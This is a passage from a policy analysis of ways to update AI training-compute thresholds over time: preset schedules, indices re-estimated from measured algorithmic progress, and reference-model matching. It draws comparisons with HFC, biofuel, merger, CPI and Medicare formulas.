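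Congress could calculate the limits from past figures, without forecasting anything. The baseline is the average for 2011 to 2013 plus small percentages of the 1989 figures for two older families of gases. Each gas counts according to its exchange value, which measures how strongly it warms the climate and is 14,800 for HFC-23 and 124 for HFC-152a. A company can therefore comply by switching to a weaker gas as well as by selling less.

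EPA enforces the limits with allowances, which companies need to produce or import the gases. It issues each year's allowances the previous October. Consumption, which the Act defines as production plus imports minus exports, was roughly 253 million tonnes in 2023 according to EPA, weighted by exchange value. The cap that year was 273.5 million (EPA, 2024). EPA's draft *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) shows production well below its limit from 2022 to 2024 and consumption much closer to its own. A drawback of the advance notice was that imports more than tripled between 2020 and 2021, which EPA takes as evidence that companies were stockpiling before the first cut.

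Manufacturers could meet the limits because they had other gases to use. In its demand model, which is based partly on expert judgement, EPA assumes that R-410A, an older refrigerant blend, met 43 percent of the demand for new stationary air conditioners in 2020 and 3 percent in 2025, while the share of two replacements with lower exchange values, R-454B and HFC-32, rose from 5 to 56 percent. EPA also attributes many of the shifts to separate rules that restrict HFCs in particular products, so the schedule alone didn't cause them.

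Those rules make a useful comparison because officials can change them. EPA proposed looser requirements and deadlines for air conditioning, food shops and other sectors in October 2025, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, and amended the rules in May 2026. The percentages in the schedule were still the same in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Phasedown schedule*, the online text of the federal regulation. The Act lets EPA adopt a stricter schedule, but only in response to a petition, and that power doesn't extend to a looser one. Companies that invested in new refrigerants because of the schedule have so far been able to rely on it.

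So far, however, the schedule has been tested only at its two mildest limits. In 2029 the cap on consumption will halve, from 181.5 to 90.8 million tonnes. EPA expects demand for R-410A to persist for years after that, because owners of old equipment will still need to refill it.

### A schedule that failed: cellulosic fuel

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to put set amounts of biofuel into the country's transport fuel. In 2007 Congress added a table of required volumes for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the woody and fibrous parts of plants rather than from corn starch. The table, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, rises from 0.1 billion gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

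Hardly anyone was producing the fuel when Congress set the volumes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) found little published analysis of how Congress chose them. Supporters had argued that the conversion technology was close to commercial use, while others had doubted the timetable. The first registered production came in 2012. The table below compares the volumes in the law with EPA's reduced requirements and with the credits that producers registered. Each credit stands for one gallon of ethanol or its equivalent.

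| Year | Volume in the law (gallons) | EPA's reduced requirement | Credits for fuel produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 million | 6.0 million | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 million | 10.45 million | about 22,000 |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 0.81 million | about 820,000 |
| 2014 | 1.75 billion | 33 million (proposed) | about 33 million |

The programme survived because Congress had included a waiver, which requires EPA to cut the requirement to projected production when that falls short of the volume in the table. Refiners could also buy credits from EPA in place of fuel that hadn't been produced. Much of the growth in 2014 came after EPA had approved new ways of making qualifying fuel, mostly compressed and liquefied gas, so producers met more of the target partly because more kinds of fuel counted.

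Congress did not correct the volumes in its table. The Congressional Research Service listed fourteen bills on cellulosic fuel from 2011 to 2015, several of which would have changed the volumes or the way EPA projected them, but none became law. In 2022, the last year in the table, EPA's final requirement was still more than 96 percent below the volume set in the law, according to the online programme summary *US: Fuels: Renewable Fuel Standard*.

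A stronger clause in the law requires EPA to rewrite the rest of a table after it has waived at least 50 percent of one year's volume, or at least 20 percent two years in a row. EPA cut the 2010 volume by 93.5 percent, but the clause bars changes for any year before 2016, so the first six years of the table stayed in the law long after it had proved useless.

Correcting the number each year wasn't easy either. EPA based its 2012 requirement on producers' own plans but still required nearly 500 times as much as they made, and a court later struck the requirement down. EPA's forecasts have improved a lot but are still inaccurate. It projected 1.09 billion credits for 2024 and then had to waive part of that requirement (EPA, 2025). Its latest rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (EPA, 2026), partly waives the volume for 2025.

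### Which one a compute schedule resembles

A compute schedule looks like the HFC table, with a falling number, a known baseline and perhaps a floor, but it works more like the cellulosic table, which was a forecast of technical progress written as a legal requirement, because it has to match something outside the law. The HFC limits don't. EPA controls how many allowances it issues, and if manufacturers adopt substitutes faster than Congress expected, they use less than the limit. But a compute threshold has to match the constant-capability level, which depends on research that legislators neither direct nor fully see.

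Legislators would have better evidence for a compute schedule than Congress had in 2007, when it set targets for cellulosic fuel that no one had yet produced commercially. Researchers have more than a decade of data on language models. They also know the direction of change, and even a poor guess at the rate will usually be better than no decline. But legislators would have less time to notice a mistake. The AIM Act takes until 2036 to reach its 85 percent reduction, while a threshold that halves every 8 months falls by as much in 22 months. The Act provides for reviews of substitutes every five years, but if the compute needed for a given level of performance actually fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be 43 times too high after five years.

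A wrong compute schedule would also be harder to notice. When cellulosic fuel didn't appear, refiners couldn't buy the gallons that the law required, and EPA's records showed the shortfall. Developers can comply with any compute threshold, so a wrong one would leave no such shortfall. They would complain about needless notifications if the threshold were too low, but developers whose models escaped notification because it was too high would have no reason to say so. Pressure to correct the schedule would therefore come mostly from those who want the threshold raised, and a review clause would have to require officials to look for missed models.

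A preset schedule is hard to beat on predictability if the law sets out a table of thresholds by date and applies the one in force on the day training starts. The HFC limits show that companies can rely on such a table even while officials are relaxing related rules.

The accuracy of a preset schedule depends on how long it runs. If the threshold halves every 8 months, it stays within a factor of 3 of the constant-capability level for more than 18 years if that level falls 3-fold a year, but for only about 17 months if it falls 6-fold and 10 months if it falls 10-fold. This is a strong argument for an early expiry date. However, developers may need up to a year and a half between first plans and a finished model, so a schedule much shorter than two years would lose the advance notice that makes preset schedules attractive. After two years, the threshold would be 4.5 times too high if the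 level fell 6-fold a year and 12.5 times too high if it fell 10-fold, and legislators would have to pass the next schedule on time.

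## Re-estimated indices: cutting the threshold by measured progress

A preset schedule keeps cutting the threshold at its assumed rate even if that rate turns out to be wrong. A re-estimated index uses measured progress instead. At each update, a public body divides the threshold by *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since the last update. Whether an index does better than a schedule depends on how precisely anyone can measure a year's progress and how long it takes to update the law with the result.

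### One update

Suppose the law requires a new threshold every 1 January, and the body closes its data on the previous 30 September. For the first update, it collects the training compute, release date and test scores of models released up to 30 September 2027. In October it estimates how far the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since January. In November it publishes the new threshold with its data and method, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation and developers have some notice. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, *g* for these nine months is 2.3, and the threshold falls from 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2028. Later updates cover twelve months, so at the same rate the next one divides the threshold by 3, giving 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2029.

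The body first has to choose which models count. Ho, Denain and colleagues found an annual factor of about 6 among the most capable models of each period, but about 9 among the models that used compute most efficiently. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 using the first group and 1.1 × 10^25 using the second. The second group suits a falling threshold better, because setting the threshold requires knowing the smallest run that can produce the capability. It is also more prone to error, because any model whose compute has been underestimated will look unusually efficient and end up in the group.

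The choice of tests is harder to settle permanently. Models soon outgrow each test, so the body has to keep adding new ones and placing them on the same scale as the old ones. The method used by Ho, Denain and colleagues can fit the same scores equally well on many scales, so they fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, at zero. A law would need a similar anchor, or successive updates wouldn't be comparable. It would also need rules for weighting tests, because splitting one test into two similar halves doubles its influence on the result.

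The annual estimate of *g* will jump around, so the body will probably average it over several years. A three-year average deals well with a sudden advance. An advance the size of the transformer's, a factor of 7.2, would multiply each of the next three cuts by 1.9, and the threshold would then have caught up. But it would never catch up after a lasting increase in pace. If the annual factor rose from 3 to 6 for good, the averages would be 3.8, 4.8 and then 6, and from the third cut on the threshold would be twice as high as it would have been without averaging.

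Legislators may also want to limit the size of any one cut, for example to a factor of 4. The limit would matter most in years with a major advance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and expect future progress to come in similar jumps. If an advance worth a factor of 7.2 came on top of the usual factor of 3, the measured *g* would be 21.6. The threshold would fall by only a factor of 4 and remain 5.4 times too high unless the law carried the rest over. Even then, if ordinary progress continued, the body would need seven yearly cuts, counting the first, to clear the backlog.

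### Correcting an old estimate

Suppose the body measures a factor of 2 for the first year and 4 for the second, then finds an efficient model it had missed and corrects the first figure to 3. If each update divides the last threshold by the newest *g*, the threshold after two years is 1.25 × 10^25, and later updates never account for the missed progress. The law can instead divide the original 10^26 by the latest estimate of total progress since January 2027. This corrects the error by lowering the threshold to 8.3 × 10^24, but developers face a sixfold cut in a year when progress was only fourfold.

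US merger law uses a fixed base of this kind. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and Congress set the threshold at $50 million. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted that amount every year for the change in gross national product since the year ending September 2003, so an error in one year's figure doesn't carry over into later thresholds. The Commission publishes the new threshold in January, and it takes effect 30 days later. It was $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026. It fell in 2010 and 2021, after the economy shrank.

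This is probably the closest legal model for a compute index, since it also decides who has to notify a regulator and changes by formula without a vote. But a month's notice is enough only because the amount changes by a few percent a year. Government statisticians also measure national product for many other purposes, with data from the whole economy. A body that estimated *g* would have far less data and would have to track a number that may change sixfold in a year.

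### How uncertain one year's cut would be

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues summarise their result as a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of around 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a full year's cut would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the same cut calculated from their more detailed results.

| Analysis | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Threshold after one year, central estimate | Threshold after one year, interval |
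|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred statistical model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Ten best-fitting models together | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Preferred model without transformers | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | 3.9 × 10^25 | no usable limits |

The central estimates are reassuringly close, but the intervals differ much more. In the second row, the upper limit is 160 times the lower one, and the only change is that the team no longer assumes its preferred model is right. In the third row, the team used roughly half the data, and the result was no longer statistically significant. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse.

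These intervals also describe an average over more than a decade. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their method can't reliably measure progress over shorter periods, and a rough calculation suggests the error would be large. When data are spread evenly over time at a fixed density, the margin of error on the slope of an ordinary trend line is proportional to the length of the period raised to the power −1.5. Their main estimate uses about 180 models from roughly eleven years, and its interval is a factor of 1.9 either way. Three years of data at the same density would give a margin seven times as wide on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of more than 80 either way. To get back to 1.9 with three years of data, the body would need about 800 models a year with known compute.

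There are more models now, about 330 a year in the dataset of Mertens and colleagues. If each model is equally informative, this would reduce the three-year margin to a factor of about 2.7, which is enough to distinguish an annual factor of 3 from one of 10, but not from one of 6.

Errors from several updates may partly cancel out. If each yearly estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.9, independently of the others, the threshold after three years would be off by up to a factor of about 3. If the body made the same error every year, the threshold would be off by a factor of almost 7, and the index would drift as a preset schedule does.

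### Lag

Even a perfect measurement is out of date by the time it takes effect. In the yearly cycle above, the threshold that applies on 1 January reflects progress up to the previous September. It stays in force for a year while algorithms improve, so by 31 December it is 15 months behind. The table gives the ratio of the threshold to the constant-capability level just after a cut and just before the next one, assuming the body measures *g* exactly.

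| Update rule | True annual factor 3 | True annual factor 6 | True annual factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months, data 3 months old | 1.3 to 2.3 | 1.6 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.6 |
| Every year, data 3 months old | 1.3 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 9.4 | 1.8 to 18 |
| Every year, with 12 months' further notice | 3.9 to 12 | 9.4 to 56 | 18 to 180 |

As long as algorithms improve, lag always leaves the threshold too high, but the error has a ceiling. With a true annual factor of 6, the 8-month schedule is 9.5 times too high after three years and 43 times after five, while a yearly index without further notice is never more than 9.4 times too high, however long it runs. The third row, which adds a year's warning of each new number, is much less attractive. At the same factor of 6, it would leave the threshold 56 times too high by the end of the third year, a larger error than the 8-month schedule's after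 five.

The body could shorten the lag by projecting the latest *g* forward to the date when the threshold takes effect, but part of every cut would again be a forecast.

### The missing data

The body needs the training compute of many models to calculate *g*, and developers have become more secretive about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly rating of AI developers, gives them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. These figures are most of the inputs for the two usual ways of calculating compute.

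Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that outsiders can still estimate a model's compute. Erben and colleagues report that the two ways of calculating it usually agree to within a factor of 2, even when some inputs are guesses. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but if *g* depends on a few very efficient models, a factor-of-2 error in the estimate for one of them can move the threshold by the same factor.

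Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only slightly better documented. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on such models. Twenty-nine gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the compute, and only one gave both figures and the mixture of training data. Language models coded the reports, and no human has yet checked the results. The sample also left out models without a linked paper, so disclosure across all open-weight models is probably worse.

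Legislators could require developers to report. A compute law already does this for models above the threshold, but the models that matter most to the index are below it. Suppose the threshold is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and a developer reaches the January 2027 capability with 2 × 10^25. That run would show that the compute needed has fallen fivefold, but the developer would not have to tell anyone. The law would need a second, lighter reporting duty for smaller runs, perhaps covering only compute and a few test scores. Small developers, whom a high threshold is supposed to spare, would then have to file reports.

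### Testing methods directly

A body that can't rely on published models could measure progress by experiment. It would train models with one year's methods and again with the next year's, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

Developers do this already. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of models of increasing size on which the team tests every proposed change to its pre-training methods. The team first fits a curve to the existing method:

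L = a × C^b + c

L is the prediction error, C the training compute, c the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants, with b negative. If a changed method reaches error L with compute C, its compute efficiency is the compute that the old method would have needed for the same error, divided by C:

CE = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b) / C

If b is −0.1, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, a change that lowers the removable error, L − c, by 5 percent at the same compute has a compute efficiency of 1.67. The tests must be precise, because a mistake of 1 percent in the removable error shifts the result by about 10 percent.

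If the body compared a whole year's methods with the previous year's in this way, CE would be its *g*. It couldn't assemble the figure from published results. Türkoğlu found controlled tests for only 19 of 73 claimed innovations, and the gains from separate innovations overlap. The body would also need to know the newest methods, many of which the leading developers keep secret.

Erben and colleagues call experiments of this kind prohibitively expensive, and ask whether the authorities that enforce the EU Act could set aside resources for targeted ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the difference. Whether they could depends on the size of the models. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how design choices affect the handling of long texts, required 26 training runs, which took about 170,000 H100-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, that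 is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about a quarter of a million dollars at MIRI's price, an amount a government could easily afford.

But the average run in that study used about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. One comparison at 10^26 FLOP needs two runs and would cost about $200 million. At 10^24 FLOP it would cost about $2 million, so a well-funded agency could afford a dozen a year. Tests at that size would understate progress at 10^26 FLOP if larger runs gain more from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The error should shrink as the threshold falls towards sizes that the agency can afford to test.

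### Bias that repeats every year

More data reduces random error but not bias. The best-known example of a biased index is the US consumer price index, which the government uses to raise pensions and income-tax brackets. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to examine it. The Boskin Commission concluded in 1996 that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. More than half of the overstatement came from new and improved products, which the statisticians captured late or not at all. The rest arose because the index did not fully account for shoppers switching to cheaper goods and shops.

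A one-point error matters little in a single year, but this one had the same sign every year and compounded. The commission calculated that it would add about a trillion dollars to the national debt by 2008. Other economists disputed the commission's figure for product quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later improved its method but did not revise the index values it had already published.

A compute index would have the same kind of problem, with larger numbers. Developers who train for the chosen tests would make progress look faster than it is, and those who keep efficient models secret would make it look slower. If the body measured a 3.6-fold gain every year when the true gain was threefold, the threshold would be about 2.5 times too low after five years. Using a fixed base wouldn't help, because the total would be as biased as the yearly figures. A periodic outside audit might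 help if the auditors used a different method from the body's.

### Cuts that legislators refuse

In 1997 Congress gave Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, a formula to restrain spending on doctors. Each year officials calculated a target, called the sustainable growth rate, from doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth and changes in the law. If spending exceeded the target, the formula cut doctors' fees for the following year.

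A cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002. Congress then blocked every later cut, passing 17 laws to do so. The formula compared total spending with the total target over many years, so postponing a cut usually made the next one larger. In 2015 doctors faced a cut of 21 percent, and Congress abolished the formula instead.

Another cause was that officials had set the targets for 1998 and 1999 too low, partly because they underestimated how many patients would stay in the traditional programme, and the law didn't let them correct the figures. Congress allowed corrections in 2003, which turned a planned cut of 4.4 percent into an increase of 1.6 percent.

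A compute index with a limit on each cut and a carried-over balance would work much like the Medicare formula. If legislators suspended it for two years while the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year, the threshold would be due to fall by a factor of 27 at the next update. With a limit of 4 on each cut, and progress continuing at the same pace, catching up would take eight yearly cuts. Each suspension would make the next one more likely. The parallel isn't exact, since a lower threshold brings tests and paperwork, while the Medicare formula took money from every doctor in the programme. But startups and universities that expect to come under the law would have good reason to lobby against the cuts. The merger threshold is a poor guide to how legislators would react, because it usually rises and frees companies from a duty.

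### Reviews by officials instead of a formula

The proposal for the EU by Erben and colleagues has no formula. The enforcement authority would review the threshold twice a year with advice from technical experts. It would consider how many models are above the threshold, how much more capable recent models have become, and any evidence of algorithmic progress. Elsewhere in the study, they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body, which would build up expertise and could react to a breakthrough at any time.

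An index sets the new threshold from *g* alone, while a review treats *g* as one consideration among several. If the compute needed for a given capability halves in six months, an index halves the threshold. Reviewers with the same evidence might leave it alone because they already have more models than they can examine, or raise it, which is the direction Erben and colleagues expect. If nobody acts, an indexed threshold still changes, but a reviewed one stays where it is, as the EU's has so far.

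Reviewers can, however, throw out an estimate that is plainly wrong, and they can consider risk as well as capability. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds to reduce uncertainty for developers. They also mention minimum periods between changes and an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

An index could also have an emergency procedure, but it would need a reliable alarm. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested one on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability gains within two to three months, but when the pace hadn't changed, it still reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. On real data, they found that capabilities had risen 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before, just below their criterion of a doubling. Such an alarm is a good reason to call a meeting, but it has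 too many false positives to change a legal threshold by itself.

### Predictability and accuracy

Under the preset schedule, a developer who starts planning in January 2028 for a run that begins in January 2029 knows that the threshold will be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the yearly index, it knows only the current threshold of 4.4 × 10^25, and it will learn the next one in November, after it has bought or rented most of its chips. If it assumes a halving time of 5 to 14 months, it can expect a threshold between 8.3 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25, so a run of 10^25 FLOP could fall on either side. If each cut is limited to a factor of 4, the threshold can't fall below 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer can go ahead knowing that its run will stay under it. The limit therefore makes the threshold more predictable than a few extra weeks of notice would.

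An index's advantage is its accuracy over the long run. If the body's errors are mostly random and the law uses a fixed base, the threshold stays within a limited distance of the constant-capability level, while a wrong schedule's error keeps growing. But with the data available in 2026, the body couldn't measure a single year's progress well enough to justify a yearly cut. With three or more years of data, it could probably tell whether an assumed rate was badly wrong, if developers had to report the compute of models both above and below the threshold.

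## Reference-model thresholds: deciding when another model matches the reference

Under the third design, the threshold equals the training compute now needed to match a named reference model, M. A public body must decide that another model matches M before it can count that model's compute, and the rule it uses to decide can move the threshold by as much as a year of algorithmic progress would.

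Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter because such tests are hard to carry out and come too late. A reference-model threshold avoids part of this objection because the public body tests a few finished models from time to time, while developers still only have to count their own operations before they train.

An early text of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large models, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to such a model on common benchmarks, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That wording leaves open which benchmarks count and how similar the scores must be. By July, the bill defined covered models by compute and cost instead, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The governor vetoed the bill in September (Foley, 2024).

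### Four ways to define a match

A regulator could compare the models' prediction error, the measure behind the 8.4-month halving time. This measure is precise, and scaling laws connect it to compute. But reasoning training improves what a model can do without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same error can differ a lot in ability. The regulator would also need the probabilities each model assigns to the next token, which developers don't always reveal.

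A composite score combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues to current data. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks (in which a model acts step by step with tools). On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single number hides specialisation, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that includes images, than their overall capability predicted.

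A stricter law could require the rival to be at least as good as M on every test. If that rule were applied literally, even an exact copy of M would almost always fail. Models answer with some randomness, so the copy would have about an even chance of scoring below M on any one test, and would equal or beat M on all of ten tests about once in a thousand attempts.

Finally, the law could compare models only on the few dangerous capabilities that led legislators to act. The invented scores below show how the four definitions give different results. Test scores are percentages.

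| Measure | Reference M | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.95 |
| Science questions | 70 | 74 | 58 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| Programming | 75 | 69 | 77 |
| Work with software tools | 55 | 53 | 49 |
| Average of the four tests | 65 | 67 | 60 |
| Attacks on software | 40 | 36 | 43 |

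If matching M means equaling its prediction error, neither rival does so, and the threshold stays at 10^26. It also stays there if a rival must be as good as M on every test, because neither is. If the average is used instead, X matches M and the threshold falls to 4 × 10^25. If only attacks on software count, Y matches M but X does not, and the threshold falls to 1.5 × 10^25.

The last definition fits the law's purpose best, but a developer can specialise a small model in one field, as Y's developer did. The threshold would then cover every general model trained with more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of those couldn't do what Y does. A better rule would probably require one model to match M on both the composite and the dangerous capabilities. Neither X nor Y would pass, so the threshold would fall later, but a specialised model alone couldn't lower it.

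### A composite for the EU

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses a reference model to decide which models are among the most capable. It is one of six outside studies on general-purpose AI that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in October 2025, including the one on compute by Erben and colleagues.

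They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), GPQA Diamond (very hard expert-level questions), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This sum captured 69 percent of the variation. With each benchmark score written as a number from 0 to 1, it is:

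Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, the illustrative reference, has a composite score of 0.99. Eight models score higher, but only four of them beat GPT-4o on all four benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, has a composite score of 1.11 but trails GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro (71.4 against 73.5 percent) and HumanEval (82.3 against 90.2). The disagreement shown in the invented table is therefore common among real models.

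Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changes when they remove a benchmark. This supports the ranking as a whole, but a reference-model threshold depends on the models closest to the reference. Mistral Large, at 0.94, is so close to GPT-4o that a small change in the weights could reverse their order.

To save money, they would test in stages and stop testing any model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. In their data, this first step would remove 19 of the 33 models but none of the eight that beat GPT-4o.

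Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the reference level every six months, because the Act's phrase "match or exceed", which *Recital 111* repeats, refers to the most advanced models. They expect the level to rise. In July 2025 they already thought that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

A fixed reference and one that follows the most capable models soon give different results. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the most capable model on the ECI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, according to Epoch AI. A new model that scores 140 easily matches a reference fixed in 2024 but falls far short of the most advanced models of 2026. To use a fixed reference, the EU would probably have to change more than the number in the threshold, since Article 51, as the AI Act Service Desk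 reproduces it, requires the Commission to keep its thresholds in line with the state of the art.

### Showing that two models are equal

Suppose M answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a rival answers 70. If one treats the two sets of answers as independent, the gap isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, meaning chance could plausibly have produced it. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the gap would be highly significant. If the law treated "no significant difference" as a match, the rival would match M on the short test but not on the long one, so a less precise test would make it easier to lower the threshold.

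An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The regulator first chooses a margin, the largest difference it will ignore, and declares a match only if the data rule out a larger one. The usual procedure, TOST, consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction. Analysts calculate a 90 percent interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. A reference-model threshold needs only one of the two tests, because a rival that is better than M also shows that M's capability now takes less compute to reach. In the 100-question example, the interval for the rival's shortfall runs from about 0 to 20 points, so the regulator couldn't declare a match at a margin of 5 or even 15 points.

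A conventional test can also detect a difference between scores that an equivalence test counts as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. For four models, a conventional test on matched puzzles detected a difference between the languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points, so all 12 models' scores counted as equivalent across the two languages.

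Statistics can't determine the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of its scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 and also reports results for 3 and 7. The difference a researcher can ignore depends on the research question, while a regulator's margin depends on how much extra risk it accepts.

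A narrow margin also requires a long test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)^2

Here m is the margin and s is the square root of the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. The constants give a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring a match and an 80 percent chance of recognising a match when the models are equally good. For MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, Singh calculates that the test needs 962 questions at a margin of 3 points, 2,164 at 2 points and 8,656 at 1 point.

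Singh's figures are for a model and a compressed copy of it, which disagree on about 14 percent of MMLU questions. Separately trained models disagree more. If exactly one of them were right on 30 percent of the questions, a margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 questions. Many benchmarks are much shorter, so a regulator would have to pool several or accept a wider margin. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. A law could state one.

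### What a wider margin does to the threshold

A model that matches M within 2 points also matches it within 3, so widening the margin can add matches but never remove any. The threshold is the lowest compute among the matching models, so a wider margin either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the prediction errors of models with small differences in design. Five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A tolerance of 0.03 can greatly reduce the compute needed to match M. If the removable part of M's error is 1 and the scaling exponent is −0.1, a model needs 18 percent less compute than M if its error is 0.02 higher, and 26 percent less if its error is 0.03 higher.

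The effect is larger on the ECI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the original scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues and 23.8 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the old scale equals roughly 23 ECI points. By their estimate of the gain from more compute, a tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 9 ECI points. The table shows the smallest run, using the same methods as M, that would count as a match on the law's first day if the regulator could measure capability perfectly.

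| Margin in ECI points | Smallest matching run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

With a margin of 5 points, the threshold could fall by almost a factor of 4 before algorithms had improved at all. But the margin lowers the threshold by the same factor in 2030 as in 2027, whereas the error in a wrong preset schedule grows every year. Legislators could also correct for the margin by naming a reference model slightly more capable than the level they worry about.

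Uncertain measurements, by contrast, can delay lowering the threshold. Suppose the reference were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, and the margin were 3 points. Microsoft's small model Phi-4, released in December 2024, scores 131.0. But Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Phi-4 runs from 125.3 to 132.4, and its lower end is below the 127 needed for a match, so Phi-4 wouldn't count. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model released two weeks later, would count, because its interval runs from 128.6 to 135.6. The regulator would have to run more tests on Phi-4 before it could lower the threshold to Phi-4's compute.

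The uncertainty also varies a lot between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar composite to track prices, adjusts its least precise estimates towards the average for models released around the same time. This is sensible for a price index, but here it could make a barely tested model appear to match the reference just because it is new.

### Tests that models have outgrown

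Near the top of a test's scale, large differences in capability produce small differences in score. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the relation with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply the score rises with C. For WinoGrande, the common-sense test that fixes the scale, D is 0 and α is 1. The curve gives o1 a score of 90.7 percent and GPT-5 93.4 percent. If GPT-5 were the reference and the margin were 3 points, o1 would match it, even though the capability gap between them corresponds to about nine times as much compute.

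Many tests are already in this range. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that one model answered every question correctly on an official US law school admission test and that the other frontier models scored between 92 and 99 percent.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one point of its maximum. That rule suits a reference that moves with the frontier. When the reference model M is fixed, a benchmark's usefulness depends on M's own score. If M scores 50 percent, a rival that scores 99 has clearly passed it, so the test still works years after the best models have come close to the maximum. A regulator should therefore choose tests on which M scores near the middle. It could then keep them much longer than a body that runs a re-estimated index, which also has to measure progress at the frontier.

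### Test questions in the training data

If a test stays in use for years, its questions and answers can leak into training data, and a model can then repeat the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. M would have been trained before most of the leaks and later rivals after them, so the error would nearly always make matching M seem to take less compute than it does.

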